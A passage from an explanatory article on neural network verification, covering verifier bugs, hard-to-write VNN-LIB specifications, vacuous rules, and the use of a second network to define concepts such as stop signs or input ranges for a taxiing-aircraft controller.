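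Errors caused by one bug are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be very different. Certified training may raise the risk further, because gradient descent moves the weights wherever the bound improves, even if it improves only because it has become wrong. All of this is an inference from how the methods work, not an experimental finding. Researchers could test it by comparing how often verifiers wrongly accept ordinary networks with how often they wrongly accept networks that a loop has repaired. A sensible precaution is to check the final network with a verifier or proof checker that was not used in the loop.

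Reusing earlier results can spread an error. If a bug made the verifier of Elsaleh and colleagues record a false conflict, it would skip the same inputs in every later query that reused that conflict.

### Writing the rule down

Even a correct proof covers only the rule that someone wrote down. The competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, describes counterexamples instead of the desired behaviour, so whoever writes a rule must negate it by hand. To require f(x) ≥ 0.1, the file must describe an input with f(x) < 0.1. Cordeiro and colleagues show that one line of mathematics stating a robustness rule can become a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, which makes mistakes hard to spot.

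Some mistakes in a rule would make enforcement trivial. Suppose a typo made a rule apply only when the distance to an aircraft is both below 1,500 and above 1,800 feet. No input would meet that condition, so every network would satisfy the rule, and an enforcement loop would stop in its first round with a valid proof.

Better languages can prevent some of these errors. CAISAR and Vehicle let the author state a rule in a form close to ordinary mathematics, link it to a dataset and have a program translate it for the verifier. The original VNN-LIB could refer to only one network at a time. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can refer to more than one and has a formal grammar. Competitors used it to check 50 monotonicity rules for ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

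A specification language doesn't help if people can't define the property they want. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car that must slow down when a stop sign appears ahead. To state this as a rule about pixels, someone would have to describe every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. They argue that anyone who had such a description wouldn't need machine learning to recognise the signs.

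They also note that counterexamples to global properties often look nothing like the inputs a network receives in use. These counterexamples waste time in verification, and in enforcement they may also reduce accuracy, because the correction step changes the network to fix behaviour that would never have occurred.

### Using a second network to define the rule

Xie and colleagues propose to let another network, g, define the difficult concept. If f controls the car, the rule becomes

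g(x) = "stop sign" ⇒ f(x) = "slow down".

This is a property of two networks that receive the same image, so a verifier can check it by treating them as one larger network. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on the verifier Marabou and tested it with networks that recognise traffic signs and handwritten digits.

The proof is useful only to the extent that g recognizes stop signs correctly. If g misses a sign behind a branch, the rule does not require the car to slow down, and the proof remains valid. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, enforcement will train the car to brake for balloons. A search for counterexamples may also find meaningless patterns that g classifies as stop signs, and the loop would then waste corrections on them.

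Errors that f and g share are the hardest to notice. If neither network has learned to recognise snow-covered signs, both will indicate that there is nothing to brake for, and the verifier will find no violation. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks as reference standards. Every manufacturer would then have to meet the same rule, but none of their proofs would cover signs that the regulator's network failed to recognise.

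A second network can also define which inputs a rule covers. One competition set concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. An image generator placed in front of this controller takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces an image the camera might record. The combined network has four inputs instead of one for each pixel. Eight of the tools settled all 60 cases, 59 of them with a proof. These proofs cover every image the generator can produce for the permitted inputs. If the generator never learned to produce images of a vehicle parked on the taxiway, the proofs don't cover how the controller responds to one.
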